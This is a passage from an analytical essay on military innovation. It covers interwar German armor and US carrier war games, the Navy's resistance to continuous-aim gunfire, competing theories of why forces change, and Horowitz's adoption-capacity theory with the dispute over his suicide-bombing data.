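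The German army got more out of radio because of habits older than the tank. Its commanders went forward to see the fighting, gave short orders and expected subordinates who knew the same doctrine to fill in the details. With a radio, a general could command this way while his troops moved at the speed of a truck. An army that planned every advance in detail had much less use for radio.

### Poland and France

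Germany overran Poland in September 1939, but the German army did not treat its victory as proof that its methods worked. Senior commanders had spread the armored divisions among several armies instead of massing them. Many units had halted at the first sign of resistance, and German guns had fired blindly into the morning fog and nearly hit Guderian. The army lost 218 tanks that month, while German factories built 57.

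Over the winter the Germans used what they had learned to reorganize their armored forces. The existing armored divisions had between 276 and 302 tanks each and had proved unwieldy, so the Germans moved some of their tanks to divisions that had too few. By May 1940 they had ten armored divisions instead of six, with a better balance between tanks and infantry. The British and French armies, which were still mobilizing, had no comparable experience to learn from.

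When Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, Britain and France had about 4,340 tanks on the continent and Germany about 3,863. Most of the Allied tanks were better armed and armored, and one obsolete French tank survived more than forty hits from German antitank guns. But the French had spread 36 tank battalions evenly along the border to support infantry. Germany sent seven of its ten armored divisions through the Ardennes forest on a front of 70 kilometers. On 13 May German infantry and engineers crossed the river Meuse while tanks, artillery and dive-bombers fired on the defenders. By the next day, armored units were driving deep into the French rear, and the French command was too slow to organize a new defense.

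Luck also helped the Germans. The day before the crossing, Guderian's superior, General Ewald von Kleist, asked for a less accurate kind of bombing that would have made the crossing extremely dangerous for German troops. The air force did not act on the request in time and instead flew the dive-bomber attack it had rehearsed with Guderian. The Allies had also rushed much of their best armor into Belgium, away from the main German attack, and better tank doctrine would not necessarily have prevented that mistake. The collapse of France therefore probably makes the difference in how the armies used tanks look larger than it was.

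### How planned was the German method?

Historians disagree about how far the German army had planned the kind of war later known as blitzkrieg. Castaldi and colleagues attribute Germany's distinctive approach to tanks mainly to Guderian's influence, and cite Guderian himself. Murray traces it to the 1920s and to many more people. He says that many historians looked almost entirely at the rearmament of the 1930s until the early 1980s, and that later research has shown how much the army owed to its work in the previous decade. He thinks the changes were gradual, and that Guderian's ideas spread because they fitted what German officers already believed about tactics.

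House also stresses the older tradition, but he doubts that the army as a whole believed in blitzkrieg. He argues that most senior commanders saw armored divisions as a useful specialty until France fell. Murray's own evidence gives this some support. After one tank experiment, the future field marshal Gerd von Rundstedt told Guderian that it was all nonsense.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate the German army's general doctrine from its beliefs about tanks. German officers had shared and rehearsed a doctrine of quick decisions and close cooperation between branches since the early 1920s, but the idea that massed tanks could decide a whole campaign remained a minority view until they did so in 1940. If this is right, the Germans learned quickly partly because they only had to fit the tank into a doctrine they already had, and the 1940 campaign was one of the experiments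 that showed them what tanks could do.

### War games before the carriers

The US Navy worked out much of its carrier doctrine on a game board. Admiral William Sims, who had commanded American naval forces in Europe during the First World War, at first thought carriers could not attack a foreign country without a superior force of battleships behind them. According to *Carrier Evolution V*, an account of the Navy's interwar games, he changed his mind in 1921 while watching games at the Naval War College, where he was president.

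At Newport, students commanded miniature fleets against each other. They could use aircraft largely as they liked, within limits set by officers who knew the planes. Captain Harris Laning, who ran the tactics department, recalled that some of his cleverest students told him there must be better methods and that they intended to find them. He supported their search. In a game at the end of 1923, the American side had five carriers and its opponent had four. The Americans launched 200 aircraft at once and damaged the enemy's carriers and one battleship.

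Murray thinks the most important discovery was that carriers fight in pulses. Battleships fire fairly steadily and can shift to a new target as the old one sinks. A carrier delivers its force all at once, and must then recover, refuel and rearm its planes before it can strike again. A fleet should therefore strike first and hit the enemy's carriers before anything else, and each carrier should bring as many aircraft as possible and launch them quickly.

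At the time the Navy had only one carrier, the *Langley*, a converted coal ship. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation* describes it as a good place to test tactics, though not a major technical improvement on British designs. The ship first joined the fleet's annual exercise in March 1925, according to MacDonald's *Flattops in the War Games*. That year Joseph Reeves, who had just supervised the Newport games as head of the tactics department, took charge of the ship's flying. Within a year he had raised the number of aircraft it could operate in simulated combat from 14 to 48. His crew improved the cables that stop a landing plane, invented barriers to catch planes that missed the cables, and began to park aircraft on the deck. Some experienced aviators thought these changes were dangerous, but the changes became the basis for all American carrier flying.

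A simple example shows why the number of aircraft on each carrier mattered so much. Suppose two fleets have two carriers each, one aircraft in 14 scores a hit, and two hits put a carrier out of action. If each carrier can launch 14 aircraft, the fleet that strikes first scores two hits and disables one enemy carrier, and the other strikes back. If each carrier can launch 48, the first strike scores about seven hits. Spread evenly, these disable both enemy carriers, so the enemy cannot strike back.

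### From the game board to the fleet

The War College sent its findings from the games to the fleet, which used them to design its yearly exercise, the Fleet Problem, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interwar Naval Experimentation Offers Lessons Today* explains. Many of the exercise's umpires taught at the college and used the results in its next games. The games also taught officers who were not aviators what aircraft could do, according to an account from the Hoover Institution. One of these officers was Raymond Spruance, a cruiser specialist who later commanded fleets in the Pacific.

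The ninth Fleet Problem, in January 1929, was the first with the Navy's two large new carriers, *Saratoga* and *Lexington*, which could each carry more than 80 aircraft. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* describes the exercise, in which one side had to disable the Panama Canal and the other had to defend it. The attackers lacked the fuel to send all their destroyers by a long, indirect route, so Reeves, by now an admiral, proposed to take *Saratoga* that way with a single cruiser. Early on 26 January, 140 miles from the canal, *Saratoga* began to launch 70 aircraft. They reached two of the canal's locks about an hour later and surprised the defenders, and the umpires ruled the canal out of action.

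The carriers themselves did badly. The defenders' battleships found *Saratoga* in fog after the launch and "sank" it, and a submarine soon "sank" it again. The day before, the attackers' battleships had emerged from a squall near *Lexington* and opened fire. *Lexington* should have counted as sunk, but the umpires ruled it heavily damaged so it could continue.

Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the US Fleet, devoted half of his report to aviation and worried about the dangers the carriers had faced. Admiral William Pratt, who had commanded the attackers, thought the canal was worth losing a carrier. The exercise supported both views. According to *Carrier Evolution VI*, the Navy treated a carrier with its own cruisers and destroyers as a complete unit in the Fleet Problems of 1930, which kept the striking power and offered some protection. The umpires had bent the rules for *Lexington*,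 but this did little harm because the reports still recorded how vulnerable carriers were.

Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, argues that war gaming at Newport made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the Navy's transformation. Its influence declined after 1933, but by then the Navy had made most of the important decisions. This claim calls for a little caution, because attackers in one exercise of the early 1930s successfully struck the fleet at Pearl Harbor, yet Japan was still able to do the same in 1941. Daniels, in *How revisiting naval aviation’s lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, adds that the loss of battleships in that attack arguably forced the Navy to rely on carriers. The games gave American officers a method, but it is unclear how soon they would have trusted it if their battleships had survived.

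### Britain and Japan

The Royal Navy had the first carriers and the most wartime experience with them, but van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, judges that carrier aviation was rather less successful there than in the US Navy. One reason is that the RAF controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the period between the wars, so the people who planned the fleet's battles and those who decided what its planes were for belonged to different services. This made it harder to run anything like the American cycle of games and exercises. British carriers also usually kept their aircraft in the hangar, which protected the planes but limited how many a ship could carry. Without the idea of pulses, there was less reason to accept the risks of a crowded deck.

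Japan fits less well with the idea that good war games explain good carrier forces. Its navy had a long tradition of war games, which German officers had introduced in the nineteenth century. But *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, published by CIMSEC, an American center for maritime studies, says that Japanese officers came to treat the games as predictions and their results as evidence. Daniels also thinks the Americans analyzed their trials more rigorously than the Japanese did. Yet in December 1941 Japan had a superb carrier force and used it to cripple the American battle fleet.

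Weak analysis apparently did not stop the Japanese from learning how to attack, but it hurt them in other ways. Rocky Mountain Navy's *Wargame History* (2019) quotes Friedman as saying that Japan created a powerful striking force but did not back it up sufficiently. Japanese planners changed parts of the Pearl Harbor attack after gaming it. But CIMSEC reports that games held before the battle of Midway in 1942 did not make Japanese leaders look harder at a critical part of the plan. Japan lost four carriers in that battle.

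### Good trials and wrong lessons

The German army and the US Navy both tested ideas in trials that could go wrong, and their officers could report failure without ruining their careers. Both also reliably wrote the lessons of trials into manuals and used the manuals in training. Murray explains their success similarly, but he warns that historians who work backward from a famous victory tend to leave out the accidents and the options that were not pursued.

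Britain's Experimental Mechanized Force is a good test of this explanation because it met much of the same standard. The force used real vehicles in large exercises, and the army had a new regulation within about a year. The officers correctly saw that the mixed force was slow, but they misjudged the cause. The infantry and artillery had slow or unreliable vehicles, so the trial could not show whether the problem was the branches or their vehicles. A second trial with better-matched vehicles could have settled this, but the army had dissolved the force. Some officers concluded that mixing the branches would never work, although the army had good evidence only that it did not work yet.

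American bomber doctrine went wrong in another way. The Army Air Corps had a serious school, talented instructors and an effective way to turn their ideas into official doctrine. The instructors theorized that bombers flying high in daylight would meet no serious defense and could destroy the few key points on which an enemy's industry depended. Nobody could test this properly in peacetime. The planners imagined a generic enemy and modeled its economy on America's, although Germany's had quite different weaknesses.

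Murray says the doctrine had become dogma by 1940. The air battles over Britain that year provided real evidence, but American airmen decided that it did not apply to them. Their leaders accepted that the theory was wrong only after the airmen attacked the German town of Schweinfurt twice in 1943 and lost 60 bombers each time. An efficient process for turning ideas into manuals had made the problem worse by spreading an untested idea through the whole force.

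Even Newport's games could explore only what their designers thought to include. Hoover Institution's *Wargaming* (2026) lists Japanese skill at night fighting and the suicide attacks of 1944 and 1945 among the things they missed. Daniels sees a similar danger in military games about AI. If the rules assume that an AI system performs consistently, officers may learn to trust a method that fails when the system behaves differently in the field. He would base such games on realistic trials of the system, much as Newport let people who knew the planes set the limits on what aircraft could do.

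## Who inside an organization gains or loses from change?

A well-run trial may change nothing if the people who must act on it stand to lose by doing so. William Sims, the admiral who came to believe in carriers while watching war games in 1921, had learned this twenty years earlier as a junior officer. He had good evidence that a new way of aiming guns made warships far more accurate, but the US Navy Department ignored it, then said the method was impossible, then accused him of faking his results. Elting Morison, who tells the story in *A Case Study of Innovation* (1950), was Sims's son-in-law and takes his side, but he also explains why sensible officers might have resisted.

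### Continuous-aim gunfire

In the 1890s nobody could hold a naval gun steadily on its target, because the ship rolled. The pointer, the man who aimed, estimated the range, cranked the barrel to a fixed height and waited for the roll to bring his sights onto the target. Since he took a moment to react, he had to decide to fire just before the sights reached the target. Some guns had telescopic sights, but the recoil drove them back into the pointer's eye, so he rarely used them.

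In 1898 Percy Scott, captain of the British warship HMS *Scylla*, watched his gun crews practice in rough weather. Most shot badly, but one pointer did noticeably better. Scott saw that the man was unconsciously moving his elevating gear back and forth to counteract the roll. Scott changed the gear ratio on all the ship's guns so that any pointer could do the same. He mounted the telescopes so that they didn't recoil with the barrel, and he rigged a small moving target at each gun's muzzle for daily practice. A pointer could now keep his sights on the target throughout the roll, so the method became known as continuous-aim firing.

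In 1899 five American ships each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away, and between them hit its sails twice. Six years later a single naval gunner hit a target 15 times in one minute at the same range. Comparing an outstanding gunner with ordinary ships exaggerates the typical gain, but Morison estimates that gunnery in the British and American navies improved about thirtyfold overall.

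None of the main parts was new. Ships had carried the guns and their elevating gear for about forty years. The American officer Bradley Fiske had put a telescopic sight on a ship in 1892 and had sketched the idea of continuous aim. His commanding officer condemned the sight as useless, and Fiske turned to designing a range finder.

### How the Navy Department answered

Sims met Scott in 1900, when both were serving off China. He modified the guns on his own ship with Scott's help, and after a few months of training his crews were setting records. Over two years he sent 13 long reports to Washington, but the two bureaus that received them did not reply. Sims then used more offensive language and sent copies of his reports to other officers, so that the bureaus could no longer ignore him.

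The chief of the Bureau of Ordnance, which was in charge of the Navy's guns, replied that American equipment was as good as British, so any problem must lie in the training of the pointers, which was the job of the ships' officers. He also said that continuous aim was impossible. The bureau had found by experiment that five men could not work the gear of a six-inch gun fast enough to make up for a roll of five degrees in ten seconds.

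But the bureau had run the experiment on dry land, at the Washington Navy Yard. At sea, a heavy barrel tends to keep pointing the same way while the ship rolls beneath it, so the crew has much less work to do. Several ships were already using the method when the bureau declared it impossible. When Sims persisted, officials called him a crackbrained egotist and a falsifier of evidence.

Sims then wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, a very unusual step for a lieutenant. Roosevelt brought him home late in 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice. Sims held the post for the remaining six years of Roosevelt's presidency.

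The bureaus' staff resisted partly because they had designed the equipment that Sims was criticizing. The Navy had also just won a war against Spain with the old method, although only 121 of its 9,500 shots had hit. Morison thinks it mattered more that a navy is a society built around its weapons, and its members sense that a new weapon will rearrange it. They were right in this case. Gunnery officers had been unimportant while nobody took gunnery seriously, but after 1903 they became some of the most powerful people on a ship and soon began to win more promotions.

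Morison found something similar in the steel industry. Ten American companies took up the Bessemer process, a new way of making steel, between 1864 and 1871. Nine hired experienced British workers, while the tenth, Cambria, trained Pennsylvania farm boys. The nine did better at first. But the process kept improving, and the British workers resented each change to the techniques they had mastered. The farm boys had no attachment to the old techniques, and by the end of the 1870s Cambria was far ahead.

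Morison concludes from the Navy's case that no armed force can reform itself without outside help. One episode is too little evidence for that, and the German army and the US Navy both changed largely from within between the world wars. He concedes that Sims was partly to blame, because after so many insults from him an official could not give way without looking weak. The resistance lasted only about two years, much less than the twenty years Trevor Dupuy estimates it takes to absorb a weapon. The method needed only modest changes to equipment and training, and a president who liked appeals like Sims's had the authority to impose it.

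### Civilians or senior officers?

In 2006, Adam Grissom reviewed the research on military innovation and divided it into four schools. They credit change to civilians, competition between the services, politics within a single service, or culture.

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, a 1984 book on France, Britain and Germany between the wars, Barry Posen argues that civilians play the leading part in changing doctrine. He assumes that armed forces, like other large organizations, want money, independence and predictable routines. A new way of fighting threatens all of these, so officers left to themselves seldom adopt one. In his account, civilian leaders intervene when a growing foreign threat alarms them. They usually lack the expertise to design a new doctrine, so they rely on a maverick officer who has ideas but lacks the power to carry them out.

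Posen's best-known example is Britain's air defense before 1940. *‘Despised and Neglected’?*, a history of British fighter defense, summarizes him as arguing that the RAF wanted to concentrate on bombing and the government imposed a defensive strategy on it. Work on radar began in 1934, when almost nothing useful existed, and fighters got priority from 1937. Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command, was the maverick in this case.

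Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), concluded that civilians had little influence on innovation. In his account, senior officers with conventional careers and solid reputations decide that war is going to change. They work out what new tasks this will involve and create a route to promotion for younger officers who master them. As the younger officers rise, the new method becomes normal. For example, a 1926 law allowed only aviators to command American carriers, so a young pilot could hope to become an admiral and an ambitious captain had a reason to learn to fly. Such a change takes about a generation because junior officers need that long to reach high command.

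Rosen, unlike Posen, argues that Britain's air defense evolved gradually and that the RAF's leaders had supported it since 1923. *Invented and Predicted Futures*, a paper from King's College London, likewise attributes the victory of 1940 to long development rather than to Dowding alone. This is the weakest point in Posen's theory, because a service may already have made much of the change by the time civilians intervene, and their intervention then gets credit for it.

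The British case is a problem for Rosen's theory too. The military historian Allan Mallinson writes that few RAF officers won promotion unless they enthusiastically accepted the bombing doctrine. If so, Britain got a good fighter defense without the career incentives that Rosen considers essential. His theory also leaves unclear why senior officers who succeeded under the old system would sponsor a new one. The most likely explanation of the British case combines the two theories. Airmen had been developing an air-defense system since the 1920s, and civilians later decided how much of the budget should go to fighters.

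### Rivalry and culture

Competition between services can also produce change. If no service owns a new mission, each has a reason to develop a way of doing it before the others can claim the money. In the 1950s the US Army and Air Force built very similar medium-range missiles, Jupiter and Thor, while the Navy developed Polaris, which submarines could launch from under water. Polaris became a central part of the American nuclear force.

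But rivalry between services favors changes that help win budget arguments, and those changes may not help win battles. In the late 1950s the US Army was losing money to the Air Force's nuclear bombers. It reorganized its divisions to fight on a nuclear battlefield, partly to show that it still had a role, and dropped the new structure within a few years. Rivalry can also block change, as it did when the RAF controlled the British navy's aircraft.

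Cultural theories hold that officers' beliefs limit which methods they will seriously consider. Elizabeth Kier's main case is France. In the 1920s left-wing politicians feared that a professional army might turn against the republic, and in 1928 parliament cut compulsory service to one year. French officers firmly believed that one-year conscripts could manage only slow, carefully controlled operations, so they adopted a defensive doctrine. Officers in another army might have drawn a different conclusion from the same law. On this account, the army's beliefs determined how it responded to a constraint set by domestic politics, and the German threat explains little.

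Dima Adamsky compared how the United States, the Soviet Union and Israel understood precision-guided weapons and the sensors and computers that direct them. The United States led in building them in the 1970s, but Soviet theorists were the first to argue that they would transform war, and American officers took up the idea years later. Israel used such weapons very successfully in 1982 without any comparable theory. Adamsky attributes the differences to national habits of thought. His comparison suggests that an organization can build or use a technology well before it understands it.

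Cultural explanations are difficult to test. A scholar who already knows what an army did can usually find beliefs that fit, and beliefs that hardly change cannot by themselves explain why an army changed when it did. In *Predicting Military Innovation*, a study for US Army intelligence by the research organization RAND, Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla (1999) left cultural theories out of their forecasting method because they doubted that such theories could predict much. Kier argues that the British army valued the habits of a gentleman officer over technical skill, but later historians have found that most officers, including every head of the army between the wars, accepted mechanization and disagreed mainly about its pace.

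No single school explains Sims's success. As Posen would expect, a civilian, Roosevelt, ended the resistance, but no sudden foreign threat had forced him to act. Gunnery officers won promotion, as Rosen would expect, but only after the Navy had adopted Sims's method.

### Change from below

Continuous aim began with a gun pointer who didn't know he was doing anything unusual. Grissom complained that all four schools neglect changes that start in the ranks, because they concentrate on generals, admirals and ministers. One of his examples is the German 88-millimeter antiaircraft gun. German crews fired it at tanks during the Spanish Civil War, but in 1937 an army review of antitank weapons dismissed the idea. Troops in the field used it against tanks again in the Second World War, and it became one of the most feared antitank guns.

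A Ukrainian colonel, Mykyta Zhuiko, makes a related criticism of Rosen in *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Many of Ukraine's methods for using drones came from small units and volunteers. One unit, led by Robert Brovdi, did so well that it attracted money and official support, and became a model for the rest. In February 2024 Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military. In this case senior leaders mainly selected and spread methods that others had invented, but they were still essential because a small unit cannot create a new branch or change how a whole army trains. Change from below may therefore help an organization find a good method faster more than it helps spread that method faster.

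### When change makes a force worse

Grissom also noticed that scholars rarely counted a harmful change as an innovation. Rosen, for example, looked for clear cases of bad innovation in the American military and reported finding none, though the prewar doctrine of unescorted daylight bombing seems to qualify. If researchers study only changes that worked, the people who resisted will always appear to have been wrong.

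Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, argues that change is most likely to do harm when a force's commitments grow while its money and manpower shrink. Officers then fear that they can no longer do their job. They become receptive to any new method that seems to let them do much more with much less, interpret thin evidence generously and rush the method into service. To free up resources for it, they let older skills decay. When war comes, the new method cannot do everything they had hoped, and the force has lost the skills that could have made up for the shortfall. Rosen found that tight budgets did not make innovation harder, but Kuo worries that they may lower its quality.

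His case is the British army between the wars. The British Empire was larger than ever, and the army had to police it, deal with unrest at home and meet obligations in Europe. Yet the army shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000 within two years of the 1918 armistice, and its budget fell by a quarter between 1922 and 1925. Supporters of the tank claimed that tanks fighting almost alone could win major wars, control the colonies and suppress riots, with fewer men than the army already had. J. F. C. Fuller, the most ambitious of them, thought one mechanized division would be worth at least four ordinary ones in a great war.

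The evidence for tank-heavy forces was poor. In the main exercise of 1927, Britain's Experimental Mechanized Force had to capture some high ground, but an infantry division marched overnight and got there first. In 1928 the same division, with reinforcements, fought the experimental force and a cavalry brigade to a standstill. Critics pointed out that tanks broke down often and that antitank guns could destroy them. The head of the army, General George Milne, nevertheless said the force was "on absolutely the right lines". Over the following years the army reduced the share of infantry and artillery in its planned armored division. The last version before the war had only one infantry battalion, though four later became standard. Historians of British tanks have often blamed conservative officers for holding the enthusiasts back, but Kuo argues that the enthusiasts largely got their way.

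Kuo tests whether the new doctrine did harm by looking at the war in North Africa from February 1941 to November 1942. British forces had more infantry, tanks and guns than their opponents at the start of almost every battle, their tanks were at least as good, and the open desert was ideal for fast tanks. With these advantages, Britain should have done well if its doctrine was sound.

Instead, British tanks repeatedly attacked with little help from artillery or infantry. German forces under General Erwin Rommel drew them onto hidden antitank guns and saved their own tanks for easier targets. The British failed twice to relieve the besieged port of Tobruk. They succeeded on the third attempt, in late 1941, with very heavy tank losses, but lost the port in June 1942.

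In Kuo's account, British commanders returned to older methods from July 1942, first in defense and then in attack. They spent almost two months retraining infantry, artillery and tanks to work together, and revived the creeping barrage of the First World War, in which shells fall just ahead of advancing infantry. In October they attacked at El Alamein and won their first lasting land victory over the Germans. Rommel commanded the opposing forces for most of this period, so his talent cannot easily explain why British results improved.

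In those months, Britain also got more supplies, new American tanks and a new commander, Bernard Montgomery, while Rommel was very far from his main ports. Kuo accepts that battles have several causes. His evidence makes it likely that the doctrine did harm, but it doesn't show how much.

The comparison with Germany is weaker. Kuo says that the German army did not face the same pressure, although the peace treaty limited it to 100,000 men and France and Poland were potential enemies. He argues that German officers did not feel desperate because they had a single main task and expected to rearm. That may well be true, but the theory then depends on how officers felt about a shortage, which is much harder to measure than the shortage itself. Kuo describes the German case as an illustration rather than a direct test.

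In a later dissertation, Kuo (2022) adds that the abilities a force loses through innovation may matter as much as those it gains. Delay can therefore be useful if people use the time to check the new method and maintain the old one. The American Navy's rail guns, which use electricity to fire shells at enormous speed, show why checking matters. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, officials and manufacturers called them revolutionary, but the Navy canceled the program in 2021 after fifteen years and about $500 million. The barrels wore out quickly, and the guns needed more power than most ships could supply. The Navy would have lost far more if it had already removed its ordinary guns to make room.

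The Bureau of Ordnance and the critics of the British tank force both defended older methods, and an outsider might have had trouble telling which was right. Realistic trials offered the best clue. Sims's method was already working on ships at sea, while the tank force had failed in its own exercises.

### Signs that incentives favor change

Isaacson and colleagues looked for signs of military innovation that an intelligence analyst could see from outside. They studied Israel's armed forces, the North Vietnamese army and the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay in the 1930s. Their main organizational signs were senior officers who championed a new method and career paths open to reformers, with recent failure as a possible third. All three cases were successful innovations, so the study cannot show how often forces with the same signs failed to change.

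Promotions are probably the easiest sign to observe. CIMSEC describes how the US Army twice declined to promote H. R. McMaster, an officer known for criticizing the military leadership of the Vietnam War, to brigadier general. The Army promoted him in 2008, after bringing General David Petraeus back from Iraq to chair the selection board. One promotion is weak evidence, but it is a reason to watch who sits on such boards. A better measure would be whether officers who master a new method are promoted at higher rates than their peers, and whether they go on to command major units or stay in specialist jobs. If Rosen is right, these rates should change years before the force as a whole fights differently.

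Budgets show who can start a change and who can stop it. Incentives favor fast uptake when the people developing a new method have their own money, do not need approval from the office responsible for the old one, and have their results judged by someone outside that office. When the Bureau of Ordnance tested continuous aim, it was in effect judging its own work. But supporters of a new method can be just as biased, because program managers who need money have a reason to overpromise. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recommends independent reviews and funding in stages, so that a program gets more money only as it proves itself. Kuo's argument suggests also checking whether a force is cutting older capabilities before the new one has passed a demanding test.

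Outsiders have a harder time seeing how an organization treats people who report failure, but they can often find out what happened to the last few who did. Sims, for example, had to go to the president. Good signs include a way to report problems without going through one's immediate superior, published results from failed trials, and later promotions for the officers who ran them.

These signs need to be read together. If promotions and money favor a new method but reporting its failures is dangerous, an organization will probably adopt it quickly and take much longer to discover its flaws.

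## What resources and skills must an organization have?

An organization may badly want a new method and reward the people who develop it, but still fail to master it. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and never succeeded. By 2018 the Chinese navy had worked on it for twenty years and was only starting to become competent. Both examples come from Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist who later ran the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities. His 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* is about adoption-capacity theory, which concerns the means an organization needs in order to change.

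### Cost and reorganization

In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz defines two requirements that affect how an innovation spreads. The first, financial intensity, is the resources an organization must gather to adopt the innovation. It depends mainly on the cost per unit, and is lower if civilian industry already makes much of what the adopter needs. The second, organizational capital, consists of doctrine, education and training. The more an innovation requires of either, the more slowly it should spread.

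Expensive innovations should favor states that are already strong, while cheap ones can threaten those states. Innovations that require a lot of reorganization should give their first users a longer lead. The table shows the four combinations with cases from Horowitz's book, as a student journal's *Book Review* summarizes them.

| Cost per unit | Organizational change | Horowitz's case | Expected result |
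|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Aircraft carriers | Strong states gain, and the first user has a long lead |
| High | Low | Nuclear weapons | Strong states gain, but the first user's lead is shorter |
| Low | High | Suicide bombing | Established powers are at risk from whoever can reorganize |
| Low | Low | None | Fast spread, with little lead for anybody |

Horowitz rated early twentieth-century battleships as medium in both cost and difficulty of absorption. Unfortunately, he had no case of an innovation that was both cheap and easy to absorb, the kind that should spread fastest.

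Cost may be a weaker barrier than the table suggests. As the reviewer points out, North Korea built nuclear weapons with one of the poorest economies in the world, so a government that feels threatened enough can find the money. Reorganization is harder to achieve by spending more, as the Soviet navy's experience with carriers suggests.

### Measuring the capacity to change

A rough measure of a company's organizational capital is the value of its shares minus the value of its physical assets. Armies have no share price, so Horowitz used three other indicators: how broadly an organization defines its task, how much it spends on experiments, and how old it is. He expected a force that identifies itself with one way of fighting to have trouble adopting another. Age matters in his theory because, as an organization gets older, more people who built their careers on existing methods gain the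 power to block changes. He reset a national military's age to zero after a regime change or a defeat in a major war.

By that measure the German army was very young in 1919, which is consistent with how quickly it learned to use tanks. The US Navy fits less well, since it had not lost a major war. Horowitz suggests that America and Japan, as rising naval powers, had less invested in the battleship than Britain did. The US Navy's heavy use of experiments and war games may also have made up for its age. But the theory becomes hard to refute if a high score on one indicator can always offset a low score on another.

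The *Book Review* makes a similar objection, that a scholar may infer an organization's capacity from its success. Horowitz saw this danger and insisted on measuring capacity just before an innovation appeared. His measure of what an innovation demands is more open to the objection, because he bases it on the first successful user. Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that began the modern use of suicide bombing in 1982, was new at the time, so he inferred that the method suited young groups, but the age of a single pioneer could easily have been a coincidence.

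### Suicide bombing as a test

Suicide bombing separates the two requirements well because it takes little money but demands major changes in the organization. Horowitz cites a common estimate of $150 for a bomb. Armed groups had traditionally trained members to escape capture and resist interrogation. To adopt suicide attacks, a group had to recruit differently, persuade people to accept certain death and replace those it lost.

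A group with money and willing members could still lack the knowledge it needed. When Osama bin Laden decided in the mid-1990s that al-Qaeda should carry out a major attack itself, he sent some of its senior operatives to learn from Hezbollah, despite sharp religious differences. Al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998. Members of the Palestinian group Hamas had apparently also learned from Hezbollah, after Israel deported 415 Palestinians to Lebanon in 1992.

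To test whether older groups were slower to adopt, Horowitz took a database of terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006 and kept the 233 that had attacked more than once and killed at least one person. Of these, 41 had used suicide bombing. He measured a group's age as the number of years from its founding to 2006. In his simplest model, the probability *p* that a group adopted the method follows

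log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −0.407 − 0.066 × age.

This gives a probability of about 40% for a group founded in 2006, 15% for one founded in 1986, and 5% for the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), founded in 1969. The IRA never adopted the method. One of its criteria for a successful operation was its members' safety, which illustrates what Horowitz means by a narrow idea of the task.

When Horowitz separated religious from nonreligious groups, he found a clear decline in adoption with age only among the religious ones. Their estimated probability of adoption fell from between 50% and 60% in the first five years to 27% at fifteen years and 15% at twenty-two. For nonreligious groups it never exceeded 7.5%, and the decline with age was too small to distinguish from chance. Horowitz thinks religious networks carried the know-how from group to group. Nearly all the religious groups were Islamic,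 so his data cannot show whether other religions would have had the same effect. Groups with strong links to al-Qaeda had odds of adoption more than six times higher.

### The dispute over the test

In 2014 the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalyzed the case in *The spread of military innovations*. They found that it no longer supported Horowitz's theory once they had corrected problems in his design. Horowitz published a response in January 2015, and Gilli and Gilli replied point by point in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015).

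Their most damaging criticism is that Horowitz's age variable measures how recently a group formed, not how long it operated. A group that lasted one year counts as 23 years old if it was founded in 1983 but as one year old if it was founded in 2005, even though it had no time to become bureaucratic in either case. Of the 41 adopters, 18 formed after al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001. Many of these groups' founders may have wanted to use suicide bombing from the start, in which case the groups had no old habits to overcome.

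Horowitz answered that the important distinction is whether a group began before or after suicide bombing appeared in the early 1980s. He also tried another measure of age and dropped groups that had ended before 1987. Gilli and Gilli replied that his analysis still does not separate flexible groups from groups that formed because suicide bombing had become prominent. Groups active later had also seen far more examples to copy.

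Horowitz also noted that most adopters were young when they first used the method, even in the early years. This observation avoids the odd way of counting age, but it would be convincing only if adopters were younger than comparable groups that did not adopt. Many armed groups do not last long, so most potential adopters at any given time were probably young too.

Gilli and Gilli would have preferred to measure a group's size, since much of the business research behind the theory is about large firms that fail to adapt. Horowitz called size irrelevant to his theory, although a footnote in his article had suggested that larger groups might be slower to adopt. When Gilli and Gilli tested this, size either made no difference or was associated with more adoption. Their four size bands were crude, with one running from 100 to 1,000 members, so this result is weak evidence either way.

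Gilli and Gilli also objected that Horowitz treated every group that did not adopt suicide bombing as unable to, when some may have had no use for it. They argued that groups turn to suicide attacks when ordinary attacks cannot reach well-protected targets, and they measured protection by the number of armored vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. When they included this measure, the effect of a group's age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. Horowitz objected that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, and that the vehicle data ended in 2001. Gilli and Gilli conceded that the measure was imperfect but knew of no better one. Culture may also explain why some groups did not adopt the tactic. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* argues that collectivist cultures are more receptive to it.

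Gilli and Gilli's argument about the age of groups is stronger than Horowitz's. Horowitz's figures show that recently founded groups took up suicide bombing more often, but not that older groups tried to change and could not. Gilli and Gilli's own explanation is less well supported, because a count of armored vehicles is a poor measure of how well a police station is guarded.

Much of the theory still holds. Gilli and Gilli accept that organizational obstacles slow many innovations, and they found such obstacles in their own study of armed drones. The dispute does not affect the history of aircraft carriers. The evidence that groups learned from one another is also fairly strong. Some groups may have sought out Hezbollah or al-Qaeda only after deciding to adopt the method, but they probably would not have done so if they could have learned it alone. Whichever side is right about the cause,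 a cheap method can spread quickly when people form new groups to use it, even if no existing group changes.

### Technologies with many uses

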